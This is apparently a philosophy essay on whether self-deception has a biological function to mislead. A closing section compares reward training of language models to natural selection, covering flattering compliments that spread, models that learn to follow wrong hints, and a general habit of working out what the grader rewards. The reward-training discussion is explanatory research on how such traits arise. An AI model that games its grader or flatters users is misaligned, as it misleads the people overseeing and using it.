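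Ada does not need a false belief to get these gains, however. When she and her rival look equally strong to her, she is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker. If she wrongly takes herself to be the stronger, she is worse off by c, which is 4. If she wrongly takes herself to be the weaker, she is worse off by V − c/2, which is 8. By the rule for unequal costs, she should claim whenever her chance of being the stronger is more than 4/12, or a third. Her chance here is a half, so a woman with accurate beliefs would also claim, as the overconfident Ada does. The model explains boldness, and k may stand either for an inflated self-image or for a willingness to take risks.

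In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues object to proposals based on overestimating one's chances in conflicts and to those based on deceiving oneself in order to deceive others. They call for distinguishing biases in belief, which can be optimal, from biases in outcomes, which are not. Johnson, Fowler and colleagues (2013) defend evolved biases, arguing that humans would have needed them to behave adaptively. This defence depends on the condition that McKay and Efferson identified, since a creature that could combine accurate beliefs with a suitable policy would not need the bias.

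Nobody in Johnson and Fowler's model misleads anyone else either. Rivals misjudge Ada's strength, but her confidence doesn't affect their estimates. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) adds bluffing to a model of this kind, with a penalty for getting caught. In that model overconfidence and bluffing evolve together, and individuals of high real ability may have both. But they are separate traits, so a competitor can bluff without being overconfident.

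### False beliefs that help the believer

If a policy of boldness or caution can bring the same benefits as a false belief, defenders of useful error need a case where it cannot. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for one by elimination in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). They set aside beliefs that result from damage, such as that of a patient who took his own reflection for a stranger, and the errors of systems that are working properly within their limits. For example, a car's wing mirror is designed in a way that makes other cars look farther away than they are, but the designers wanted a wider view and accepted the distortion to get it.

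An alarm clock that set itself ten minutes fast every night without its owner's knowledge could help him by misinforming him, but only until he noticed and allowed for the error. The brain can make similar corrections. People who wear lenses that turn the visual world upside down stumble at first but move normally within days. A mechanism that regularly sent false signals to the rest of the brain would therefore last only if the receiving parts could not learn to correct for them. This condition also applies to Smith's account, because his character C must go on trusting a component that regularly makes C wrong.

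McKay and Dennett reject most of the candidates they consider. They set Trivers's hypothesis aside for lack of direct evidence (their article appeared before the persuasion experiments) and cite a preliminary study as evidence against it. Strangers in the study talked briefly, then played a game in which each could cooperate with or cheat the others. Players could double the stakes with one partner, and they were less likely to choose people who had scored high on a self-deception questionnaire.

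The remaining candidate is positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or the people one loves. In one study, 95 per cent of people rated their partner above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. In another, 86 per cent of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs may keep couples together while their children are small and keep parents devoted to those children.

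In the late 1980s researchers followed gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Two thirds had died by the end of the study. The men who accepted their coming death most realistically typically died nine months sooner than those who accepted it least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and how healthy the men said they felt. McKay and Dennett favour the explanation that hopeful beliefs reduce the body's stress response, which is harmful when prolonged. A policy of acting as if he will recover could not easily replace a man's belief here, because he cannot lower his stress hormones by deciding to.

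This is still a correlation. The men who accepted death may have sensed a decline that the researchers did not measure. Van Leeuwen makes a similar objection to work on positive illusions and mental health, and argues that good spirits cause the inflated beliefs. Many able people who know their own worth are unhappy, and many people with a humble view of themselves are cheerful. Telling an optimist that she is a poor driver would disappoint her briefly but probably not change her outlook. Even if the beliefs prolong life, surviving nine months longer with a fatal disease need not mean leaving more descendants. McKay and Dennett themselves warn against confusing happiness with reproductive success.

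If they are right, this rival explanation is the closest to Smith's. McKay and Dennett write that, to get the benefit, "evolution has to misinform the whole organism". The mechanism would help by misinforming the believer, as the firefly gets her meal by misleading the male.

McKay and Dennett hold, however, that the falseness of such beliefs is not what makes them helpful, and they quote Millikan's remark that falseness could not be the point. A mother who thinks her daughter brilliant will look after her just as well if the daughter really is brilliant. McKay and Dennett therefore expect selection to have produced mechanisms for forming certain beliefs without good grounds, not mechanisms for forming false ones. The mother's mechanism misleads her only if her daughter is ordinary, whereas the orchid's scent can work only by misleading, because the orchid is never a female wasp.

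On a strict reading of Smith's definition, this mechanism does not count as self-deception, because its purpose is to produce a favourable belief and not to make her judgement misrepresent her daughter. Krstić's looser notion of being misled includes holding a true belief with too much confidence, so it could cover her whether her belief is true or false. A defender of Smith could reply that accurate judgement would already produce a favourable belief about a brilliant child, so the mechanism made a difference only for parents of ordinary children and spread because of its effect on them. This reply seems right for any belief that the evidence would have produced anyway, and it means that McKay and Dennett's observation weakens Smith's account less than it first appears to.

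### A by-product of useful habits of mind

Van Leeuwen thinks that no selection for self-deception took place. He compares it to a spandrel, the tapering triangular surface that appears wherever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used spandrels in 1979 to illustrate traits that exist only because of how the rest of the organism is built. Van Leeuwen identifies five features of the mind that together make self-deception possible:

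1. People find discomfort unpleasant in itself, including anxiety, and tend to avoid it.
2. They attend to evidence selectively. In an experiment of the 1950s, people who repeated aloud a voice playing in one ear showed no awareness afterwards of what a voice in the other ear had said.
3. Their beliefs support one another and so resist change when a single awkward fact turns up.
4. They favour theories that make their view of the world simpler overall.
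5. They know, usually without putting it into words, that some beliefs help to make themselves true. I can't jump a ditch unless I believe that I can.

In his example, Bob wants his relationship to last, but his girlfriend is planning to leave him and the signs are plain. Noticing them hurts, so his attention moves to the few signs that she will stay, and he comes to believe she will. The preference for simplicity can contribute in other cases. A voter who admits that his favourite politician is corrupt must also revise his beliefs about her promises, her honesty and his own judgement of character, so dismissing one news report may be simpler. The fifth feature does harm when people apply it where confidence makes no difference, for instance by persuading themselves that they will win the lottery if they believe they will.

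Van Leeuwen acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete, and he found no experiments on the preference for simplicity. But his evidence for the other features does not depend on self-deception. His theory also explains why self-deception persists even if it does more harm than good. Selection could not remove it without removing selective attention or stable beliefs, and people would be much worse off without those.

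He argues that Trivers needs a special module for self-deception, one that can detect when a false belief would be useful and has better information than the system it deceives. Trivers would also have to explain why people deceive themselves about their hairlines, global warming and their favourite team's prospects, topics that mostly have nothing to do with one another or with lying. He doubts that something as precise as useful self-deception would have arisen among our ancestors if they varied so little that none of them could lie calmly while knowing the truth.

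These objections are weaker against Smith than against Trivers, because Smith's deceiving component, like the orchid, does not need to know anything. In Bob's case, the component could be as simple as a link that lets discomfort direct attention. The mechanism Van Leeuwen describes could then be the one Smith needs, and they would disagree only about its history. Van Leeuwen thinks the link exists because avoiding discomfort and attending selectively are each useful. On Smith's account, the link itself must have spread or grown stronger because it made people misjudge things.

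Van Leeuwen's predictions do not distinguish between these histories. He expects people to deceive themselves about matters that affect many of their other beliefs, such as a spouse's fidelity, and not about the colour of their socks. Someone who thinks self-deception evolved to mislead would expect the same, because a false belief about sock colour brings no benefit.

Funkhouser gives the best reply for those who think self-deception is an adaptation, and he accepts most of what Van Leeuwen says. He agrees that neither the basic influence of motives on belief nor the tools people use to keep a biased belief evolved for self-deception, but he holds that self-deception may still be adaptive for some contents. Van Leeuwen leaves open that self-deception may have begun as a by-product and been useful enough that selection did not remove it, though he considers this unproven and remains sceptical.

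A trait does not gain a function merely because selection has not removed it, since selection requires variation. But people probably differ in how far discomfort moves their attention. If those whose attention moved easily when their own merits were in question left more children because they thought too well of themselves, selection favoured a stronger link between discomfort and attention because it misled them, even though the link began as a by-product. We would then expect the bias to be strongest on subjects where being wrong used to help people reproduce.

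The interview experiments do not settle whether this happened. Van Leeuwen could explain the contestants' rise in confidence with his fifth feature, since they may have known that confidence helps and talked themselves into it.

### What the unbiased ancestors would have lacked

The explanations differ over why people without a given bias left fewer descendants. If ancestors who judged their own strength accurately left fewer children than those who overrated it, they may merely have been too timid, and would have caught up if they had kept their accurate beliefs and claimed more. In that case, the inflated beliefs made people act boldly, and the boldness led to more children. Whether misleading was also selected for depends on whether the boldness came from a distorted estimate of strength or from a lower threshold for action.

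If the ancestors with accurate beliefs instead suffered more from stress, and no change of policy would have helped them, then no available alternative to the false belief could have provided the same benefit. Misleading would then be a function of the mechanism, whether or not improving health was also one of its functions.

Such accurate ancestors may also never have existed, or they may have done as well as everyone else. The bias would then be a by-product, and Sid's belief about Roz would be a motivated false belief with no function to mislead, as Mele describes it.

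Biases may differ in whether they have a function to mislead. A tendency to overrate one's children may have spread because it misled parents, while Bob's hope about his girlfriend may be a side effect of how attention works. Smith's definition would then apply to the parents but not to Bob, although both seem to be deceiving themselves in the ordinary sense. Smith would have to say that Bob is not really self-deceived, or accept that only some self-deception has a function to mislead.

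## Whether function separates intentional from merely motivated distortion

If only some self-deception has a function to mislead, something must set those cases apart from ordinary wishful bias and from deliberate deceit. Suppose that four men wrongly believe that their hearts are healthy:

- Error: the clinic sent Tom another patient's results.
- Merely motivated distortion: Ray's results are bad, but he is so afraid of heart disease that he skims them and dwells on the few normal readings.
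- Distortion whose function is to mislead: Luis treats his bad results in the same way, but because of an inherited mechanism. (This one is imaginary.) It spread because people with weak hearts had more children if they thought themselves well.
- Intentional distortion: Hugh knows that his heart is weak and decides that he would be happier believing otherwise. He looks for a doctor who tells patients what they want to hear, and when that doctor hesitates, he finds another.

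Hugh resembles an unhappy atheist whom Mele describes, drawing on Pascal. The man is convinced he would be better off believing in God, so he attends services and keeps religious company until he does believe. Mele says the man has deceived himself if there is no God and his evidence was against there being one. Mele thinks this can happen but is unlike the usual cases of self-deception.

The four men can be sorted by two conditions. The first is that selection favoured the mechanism because it misled, and the second is that the person represents misleading himself as an aim and adjusts his means to it. Luis meets only the first condition and Hugh only the second. Tom and Ray meet neither, and only Ray's fear separates him from Tom. Someone could meet both if selection had favoured a capacity for making plans like Hugh's because the plans misled people.

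It is hard to tell whether a real person is like Ray or like Luis. In a survey of a million American high school seniors, 25 per cent put themselves in the top 1 per cent for getting along with others. At least 24 in every 25 of these were wrong, but any one of them might have been right. In a commentary on Mele's article, the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Karen Leith argue that self-deceivers escape notice because each of their conclusions is plausible on its own, and the bias appears only in the aggregate. They add that vague traits help, since people can define leadership to suit themselves, and they doubt that a quarter of men would claim to be in the top 1 per cent for height. Such patterns are evidence of a motive, but they look the same for people like Ray and people like Luis.

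### Mistakes that a wish explains

The case for separating Ray from Luis begins with Austin's two donkeys, one shot by mistake and the other by accident. Austin also distinguished a simple error, as when I aim at my own donkey and hit yours because I am a poor shot. Krstić counts errors as mistakes, and his example of misleading by accident is that I mean to text you a smiling face but my finger slips and you believe that I am sad. Whether I mislead you by accident or by mistake, I have failed at something, whereas a deceiver succeeds, and Krstić therefore objects that deflationists count a failure as deceit.

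Deflationists reply that a desire-driven belief is not an innocent error, and Krstić accepts that Sid's belief is not accidental. He argues that Sid's desire explains why Sid believes that Roz loves him, but not why that belief is false.

This argument seems too quick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 students in Sid's position are not loved. If they judged their own cases as they would judge a stranger's, 8 of the 80 would wrongly think they were loved. Because they are hopeful, 40 do, so hope explains 32 of the false beliefs. Each belief is false because of how somebody else feels, but the male firefly is likewise wrong because the female belongs to another genus, and Krstić counts him as deceived. The two cases differ because the predator's flash exists as a result of having misled males, and nobody has shown anything similar about Sid's hopefulness. Ray and Luis can still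 be distinguished, but by why the bias exists and not by whether the resulting error was accidental.

Should we then say that Ray doesn't deceive himself? Krstić thinks that a theory can explain the familiar cases and still be wrong. Chemists once thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and their theory explained a great deal, but Lavoisier showed that burning requires oxygen. Mele had compared self-deception with addiction. Even if people regard addiction as a disease by definition, there would still be addicts if it turned out not to be one.

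Mele's comparison seems closer. Lavoisier had experiments against phlogiston, whereas the objection to deflationism rests on what people mean by "deceive". A difference we might expect between Luis and Ray matters more than the word. If Luis's ancestors benefited only while they were deceived, selection would also have favoured anything that made the deception harder to detect, such as forgetting who had brought the bad news. Ray's fear might have a similar effect, but nothing has refined it for that purpose.

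### Biases that all have some history

Almost every mental habit has a history of selection. Ray's fear evolved, and so did his ability to attend selectively. It may therefore seem that anyone who looks hard enough for a history of selection will end up classifying Ray's case with Luis's.

However, a trait has a function to mislead only if it was selected for misleading. Fear presumably spread because frightened animals avoided danger, and they would have avoided it just as well with accurate beliefs. The same goes for the unequal thresholds of evidence that Mele uses to explain Sid. Krstić denies that they have a function to mislead, because they serve to avoid the errors that matter most to the person, and the false beliefs they produce are mistakes.

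Learning makes this objection harder to answer. When Ray first got a bad result, he might have tried phoning the doctor, going for a run and skimming the letter. The phone call frightened him and the run helped for only an hour, but skimming the letter calmed him for months. He now skims the letter every year and has given up the other two. If learning can confer functions, as Garson holds, Ray's habit may have acquired the function of misleading him, since it replaced the alternatives because it gave him a false belief. His distortion was merely motivated the first time he skimmed a letter, but years later he is in the same position as Luis.

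The distinction still holds, but it now separates earlier and later stages of Ray's life. If functions come only from evolution, habits like his remain merely motivated, however often they have helped. Most everyday self-deception is probably habitual, so how many people fall on each side may depend more on how this dispute about functions is settled than on our evolutionary history.

Krstić includes a clause that brings his account closer to selection. If a self-deceptive behaviour leads to a further result, such as satisfying a desire, it must produce that result much better than some other action would. Like selection, this compares the behaviour with its alternatives, but it compares the actions open to Ray today and doesn't require a history in which some of them lost out. On his first attempt, skimming the letter was already the most calming thing Ray could do, though he had not yet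 learned anything.

### Soothing or misleading

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allison believes against the evidence that her daughter has no learning difficulties, and the belief quells her fear. Deflationists can appeal to function too, and may say that this soothing function, not an intention, explains why she misreads the evidence.

The two descriptions may fit a single process. In an example from Davidson that Krstić quotes, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. Similarly, in explaining away a teacher's report, Allison misleads and calms herself. If being misled calms her, her case is like the firefly's, and misleading can be a function unless only the last effect in the chain counts as a function.

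This works only if the false belief itself calms her. Hunting for faults in the report might calm her simply by keeping her busy, with the false belief as a by-product, like the heart's thump. Psychologists could test this by giving worried parents a report with many misprints, which would keep them busy but leave its conclusion standing. If these parents calmed down as much as those who found reasons to doubt the conclusion, the false belief would not be needed to calm them. If only the doubters calmed down, misleading them would be the means of calming them. Giving parents a sedative would be less informative, because a parent who is already calm has no need to explain anything away, whichever explanation is right. Even a clear result would show only how the process works now. It would support a function to mislead only together with evidence that people kept or inherited the process because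 it calmed them in this way.

### A copy with no past

Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing. If functions depend on history, none of Swampman's organs or mental mechanisms has a function. A Swampman copied from Luis would then have no mechanism whose function is to mislead him, though he would explain away bad results exactly as Luis does.

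The philosopher Robert Audi used a similar example against Mele. Audi argued that self-deception depends on the state a person is in and not on how he got there, so a self-deceived person's perfect replica is also self-deceived from the moment of its creation. Mele disagreed and compared self-deception with remembering. His own replica would seem to remember being hired by his college but would not remember it, because the replica was never hired. In the same way, Mele argued, a being that has never deceived itself is not self-deceived.

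Mele's reply shows that there is nothing odd about concepts that depend on the past, but his own conditions require only a very short past. Once a copy of Sid has himself misread one of Roz's refusals, he can meet all of them. On Smith's definition, the copy could never deceive himself unless new functions arose during his life. It is harder to believe that he could not even be deceived by someone else's lie, but this also follows, because the definition requires the victim to have a component whose purpose is to represent the world accurately. Artiga and Paternotte's definition avoids this result because it requires a function only in whatever does the misleading, which a liar can supply.

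A defender of Smith could say that "deceive" is an explanatory term, like "sunburn". A red patch that looks like sunburn is not sunburn unless the sun caused it, and doctors have good reason to distinguish the two. This seems a fair defence of the distinction between Ray and Luis, which is supposed to tell us why a bias exists. It also limits the distinction's use, because predicting what someone will do tomorrow, or talking him out of a false belief, depends on his present mechanisms, and their history matters only as evidence about them.

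### If few people are like Luis

Van Leeuwen's *Spandrels of Self-Deception* defends a by-product theory. If that theory is right, selection never favoured misleading, and almost nobody is like Luis. The distinction would still be coherent, but it would be of little use for describing people.

Finding that no mechanism was selected to mislead would count against Smith's definition as an account of what self-deception is. We would have to conclude either that Sid, Allison and nearly everyone else whom people call self-deceived are not, or that the definition is wrong. Mele's comparison with addiction supports the second conclusion. If we pick out self-deception by familiar examples and then discover that no mechanism in them was selected to mislead, we have learned something about self-deception, not that there isn't any. Smith could answer that scientists sometimes overrule ordinary speakers,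 as zoologists did in deciding that whales are not fish and chemists did in deciding that fool's gold is not gold. But those scientists had found out what fish and gold are, and could show that most of what people called by those names qualified.

Smith's account is easier to defend as a claim about one kind of self-deception. Its interest then depends on finding real cases of that kind, and learned habits like Ray's may be the most promising candidates.

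### How much planning a self-deceiver does

Luis and Hugh are both misled by something that, in a broad sense, aims at misleading them, but only Hugh has that aim in mind. For Mele, someone does a thing intentionally only if he aims at it, as an end or as a means. If Al intentionally flips a light switch and this starts an electrical fire, he need not have started the fire intentionally. So a person can intentionally ignore unpleasant evidence without intentionally deceiving himself.

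The philosopher Kevin Lynch has a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that self-deceivers act on intentions such as finding any problem with the unwelcome evidence, and that they may be trying to learn the truth. Although they do a good deal deliberately, they belong in the same category as Ray.

William Talbott thinks most self-deceivers are closer to Hugh. In his commentary on Mele, he agrees that they don't intend to deceive themselves but argues that they intentionally bias their thinking. One of his arguments is about what it is rational to do. Suppose a mother assigns a value of 10 to believing that her son takes no drugs if this is true, 6 to believing it if it is false, and at most 3 to not believing it, whether or not it is true. She is then better off believing it in either case. If biasing her thinking is easy and doesn't affect what her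 son does, any step that makes the belief more likely raises her expected value.

The calculation shows that bias would be beneficial, but not who or what produced it. If we replace the values with numbers of surviving children, we can use the same calculation to work out which mechanism selection would favour, even if nobody chose anything. Mele replies that bias is usually not chosen. Beth lingers over the photographs because they are pleasant to look at, and this leads to her belief.

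Talbott's stronger argument is that self-deceivers are resourceful. They are especially good at avoiding the thought that they believe something only because they want to, since that thought would undermine the belief. He mentions the Freemen, a white supremacist group whose members defended their doctrines with selective quotation, reinterpretation and intimidation. Talbott doubts that blind processes could do this.

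Blind processes can be elaborate, however. When a western hognose snake meets a predator, it first acts aggressively. If that fails, Krstić writes, it goes into convulsions, turns on its back, thrashes its head and lies still with its mouth open and tongue hanging out. The snake tries one method after another, but it need not have a plan, because selection could have fixed the order.

Krstić describes a harder case, a low-ranking vervet monkey named Kitui. When a new male tried to join his group, Kitui tended to give the alarm call for a leopard, and the others fled into the trees, which kept the newcomer away. Kitui seems to have intended to deceive them, though he may simply have learned that strangers leave when he calls. We could find out more by watching what he does when something threatens to spoil the trick. For example, a monkey that wants others to believe a leopard is near should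 not walk across open ground while calling. If Kitui did this, he probably did not understand that the call worked by misleading others.

The same kind of test would help with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher wants to talk, and ignores an email about her performance. Critics of the deflationary account conclude that deep down she knows the truth. But she dreads all of these things, so she may just be avoiding whatever feels bad. Suppose a friend invites her to a pleasant evening of revision, and the friend's notes sometimes have the class rankings on the back. If Ellen accepts when the backs are blank and finds an excuse when they are not, without being able to say why, she seems to be avoiding the truth itself. A tendency to avoid what she dreads would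 not explain this, unless the thought of the rankings had already upset her.

### Why people deceive themselves about some things and not others

Bermúdez thinks that only an intention can explain why self-deception is selective. Some biases operate whatever the subject. People guess, for example, that more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. But people who deceive themselves about a marriage may be realistic about their salary, however much they want a raise. In his commentary on Mele, Bermúdez adds what he calls the revision problem. Two people may hold the same belief and want it equally to be true, yet only one gives it up when the evidence turns against it. Since their desires are the same, he infers that only the one who keeps the belief intends to have it.

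Mele replies that intentions sometimes fail too, and he has since argued that selectivity is as much a problem for intentionalists as for him. Marko Jurjako adds that a desire does not always produce an intention, so intentionalists must explain why it does in some cases and not others. Chance would not explain the difference, and conscious decision would make ordinary self-deception far too deliberate.

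Bermúdez (2017), in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, looks for a middle position between these options. He draws on Aristotle's idea that practical wisdom is a kind of perception, so how people act ultimately depends on how they see their situation. A husband may see believing in his wife as an act of trust and loyalty, and want to be trusting and loyal. His intention to believe comes from this framing, without deliberation.

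This is a plausible description of many loyal husbands, but a deflationist can use it too. If doubting his wife would feel like a betrayal, then wrongly doubting her is a worse error for him than wrongly trusting her, so he will need more evidence before he doubts her. The intention seems to add nothing to this explanation unless he also goes out of his way to protect the belief, as Hugh does by changing doctors.

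A function to mislead would offer another explanation of why a mechanism like Luis's responds to only some bad news. The hognose snake plays dead only when a predator is near and threats have not worked. Luis's mechanism could likewise respond only to the kinds of bad news about which false beliefs helped in the past. However, "something triggered the mechanism" is no better an explanation than "he formed an intention" until we know what the triggers are.

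Research on emotion may supply some of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers and psychologists think that people are most likely to deceive themselves when a fact threatens them emotionally, the evidence is ambiguous and they are unlikely to cope with the truth. This might also solve the revision problem, since two people with the same desire can differ in how well they would cope. But a bias can respond to these conditions without having been selected to mislead, as Ray's fear would.

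### Aims that a person does not know about

Hugh knows what he is doing, at least at first. A person might have the same aim without being aware of it, and some psychologists have reported that people can pursue goals flexibly and unconsciously. Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett argued in 2016 that the evidence supports what they call robust self-deception, in which the unconscious mind tries to mislead the person and adapts its strategy. If they are right, deflationists have underestimated many self-deceivers, who belong with Hugh rather than Ray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the research controversial but notes that it could explain how people protect a false belief while keeping track of the evidence against it.

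Doody replied that the evidence does not establish this. There is certainly a gap, since evidence that people can unconsciously pursue some goals, such as doing well at a task, does not show that misleading themselves is one of them. Apparent strategy may also be a series of separate reactions, as with Ellen's dread. Her evening of revision would be a better test, because she would have to avoid something harmless in itself to avoid what it led to.

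Unconscious flexibility might be useful even without any intention. Stephanie Brown and Douglas Kenrick, also commenting on Mele, suggest that a man who usually denies that his wife is having an affair may still store the evidence and use it when another partner becomes available or when staying is no longer worth it. A mechanism could do this with a simple rule that keeps painful memories out of mind until circumstances change. The man's behaviour would look calculated, but nothing in him would have to represent the aim of misleading him.

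David Livingstone Smith took up the issue in 2011 in "Aiming at self-deception: deflationism, intentionalism, and biological purpose", a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers (University of New England, *David Smith has paper published in Behavioral and Brain Sciences*). For Smith, self-deception can have a biological purpose that the self-deceiver does not intend. An intentionalist could answer with Bermúdez's point that an intention need not be conscious.

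An unconscious intention would resolve the dynamic paradox, because the paradox arises only when a person knows her own plan. But an unconscious intention still requires something in her to represent the goal and choose means to reach it, while Smith's deceiving component, like an orchid's scent, represents nothing. So Hugh would differ from Luis even if Hugh didn't know why he kept changing doctors.

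Some people's self-deception could have both an unconscious intention and a biological purpose, since selection might have favoured people who formed such intentions because the intentions misled them. Supporting this would take evidence both that ancestors who formed these intentions did better because of the resulting false beliefs, and that people like Ellen turn down the evening of revision.

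## Reward training as a selection process

Ray came to skim his test results because skimming them had calmed him before. Reward training also makes a system repeat what has worked. A model's history is much easier to study than a person's, because researchers can save the model at any stage of training and compare it with later versions.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 have over 100 billion of them (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*).

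Developers set a model's parameters by gradient descent, which *The New Associationism* (2026) describes as a long series of small improvements. A computer measures the errors in the model's outputs, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce them most, makes that change and measures again. In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads hundreds of billions of words and tries to predict each next token. Every correction makes the token that came next more probable in that context and the others less probable.

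*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pretraining does not penalize the most likely continuation of a sentence for being false. Developers therefore add further training stages. In reward training, the model answers a prompt, the answer gets a numerical score, and the model's parameters change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 by rewarding answers that people judged to be good.

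Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that pretraining gives the model the correct output, while a reward only indicates how well the model did. Reward training can therefore find a better answer only if the model happens to try it.

### One step of reward training

Suppose that a model has given an answer and received a reward r. In its basic form, the update is

change in parameters = step size × (r − b) × gradient of log P(answer)

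Here P(answer) is the probability the model gave the answer, and b is a baseline, often the average reward for answers to the same prompt. The gradient has one number for each parameter, the rate at which log P(answer) rises as that parameter alone increases slightly. Training therefore makes an answer more probable if its reward is above b and less probable if its reward is below b.

Take a model that can answer a medical question either confidently or with hedges. To keep the example small, suppose that it has only two parameters, a score c for the confident answer and a score h for the hedged one, and that

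P(confident) = e^c / (e^c + e^h)

The scores c and h start out equal, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. Raters give the confident answer 0.8 on average and the hedged one 0.5, which makes the baseline 0.65. For a confident answer, the gradient is 0.5 for c and −0.5 for h. With a step size of 1, an average confident answer raises c by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 and lowers h by the same amount. An average hedged answer has the same effect, because its rating is 0.15 below the baseline and its gradient has the opposite signs.

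The expected update therefore widens the gap between the scores by 0.15, and P(confident) rises to 1/(1 + e^−0.15), or about 0.54. With a step size of 10, the gap would be 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. In a real model, all answers depend on the same billions of parameters instead of having separate scores, so a change made for one question also alters the answers to others.

### Answers as shares of a population

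Evolutionary theorists describe the spread of a strategy with the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978:

rate of change of x = x × (f − average f)

Here x is the strategy's share of the population and f is its payoff. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) explains that a strategy's share grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. If half the animals in a population have a payoff of 0.8 and half have 0.5, the average is 0.65, so the share of the first half grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.65) = 0.075.

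This is the number by which c rose. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that in such a model each score changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. It also notes that this rule is close to the replicator equation but not identical, because the same expression gives the growth rate of a share in a population but of a score in training. In the example, P(confident) at first rises at a rate of 0.0375, half as fast as the animals' share.

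The difference is larger for rare answers. If the confident answer started with a probability of 0.01, its probability would grow at about 0.003 under the replicator equation and at about 0.00006 in training, about fifty times more slowly. A variant of the training update, the natural gradient, corrects for this. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this variant matches a standard step-by-step form of the replicator equation, which multiplies each probability by e^reward and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. One such step would take the confident answer from 0.5 to 0.57.

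The mathematical likeness between reward training and natural selection is good evidence that training favours some answers in the way that selection favours some animals, but poor evidence that the favoured answers acquire functions. Bayes's rule, which updates the probabilities of rival hypotheses, also multiplies each share by a measure of success and rescales, yet nobody thinks that a hypothesis gains a function by becoming more probable. If training confers functions, it must do so because of what causes the answers' shares to change, which the equation does not describe.

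### What spreads along with a rewarded answer

Suppose that 60 per cent of the model's confident answers begin by complimenting the user, but only 20 per cent of its hedged ones do, which makes 40 per cent overall. Raters ignore the compliments. After the step of size 10, the model answers confidently 82 per cent of the time, and if nothing else changes, about 53 per cent of its answers begin with a compliment.

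Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for such effects. They measure how many times more probable each answer becomes in a training step, and call this its weight. The change in the average level of any trait is then

covariance of weight and trait + average change in the trait itself, weighted in the same way

The first term is positive when the answers that gain probability tend to have the trait. The second term accounts for changes in the trait within the same answer. It is zero for any trait that can be identified from the text alone, such as whether an answer contains a compliment, because the text is the same whichever version of the model wrote it. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average in a population over successive generations.

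In the example, there is selection of compliments but selection for confidence, to use Sober's distinction. The whole answer gets a single score, so the update can't credit one feature rather than the other for earning the reward. It can precisely credit individual parameters for producing the answer, because the gradient measures how a small change in each one alone would affect the answer's probability.

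Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as a statement that another person had suggested D, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied between runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers to each question. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one, and the formula closely predicted the change.

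They call a trait that spreads in this way a hitchhiker because the reward did not explicitly target it. The term covers two different situations. The compliments contributed nothing to the score. Following a hint that is usually right, however, helps at least a model that is bad at arithmetic get the right answer, so that habit probably spread because of what it did. In Sober's sense there was selection for it, although no rater or designer wanted it. The comparison with widowbirds raises the same problem. They treat the male's very long tail as merely correlated with success, yet in the experiment they cite, males mated more successfully after a researcher lengthened their tails with extra feathers.

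### Why some habits win over others

Selection needs alternatives, and the hint experiment suggests that in a model these are different ways of arriving at the same rewarded answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes one of them spread. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to replace the mostly verbal arguments about why certain traits become more common in reward training. The paper also tests it on several training set-ups.

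One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward itself. Simple counting makes this plausible. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 updates. If these are split between two kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 500 chances to be rewarded, and if they are split among 100 kinds, it gets about 10. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in all 1,000 cases either way. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, such a habit can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The rarer the habit is, the more varied the training must be.

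If training selects a habit in this way, the model has that habit rather than one of the tricks because the habit was rewarded where the tricks were not. The selected-effect theory requires this form of explanation.

### Persisting because of effects

Butlin thinks that learning can confer functions just as natural selection can. Training a neural network keeps the combinations of parameters that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. In the medical example, the model tends to answer confidently because raters gave confident answers high scores, and it would hedge if they had preferred hedging.

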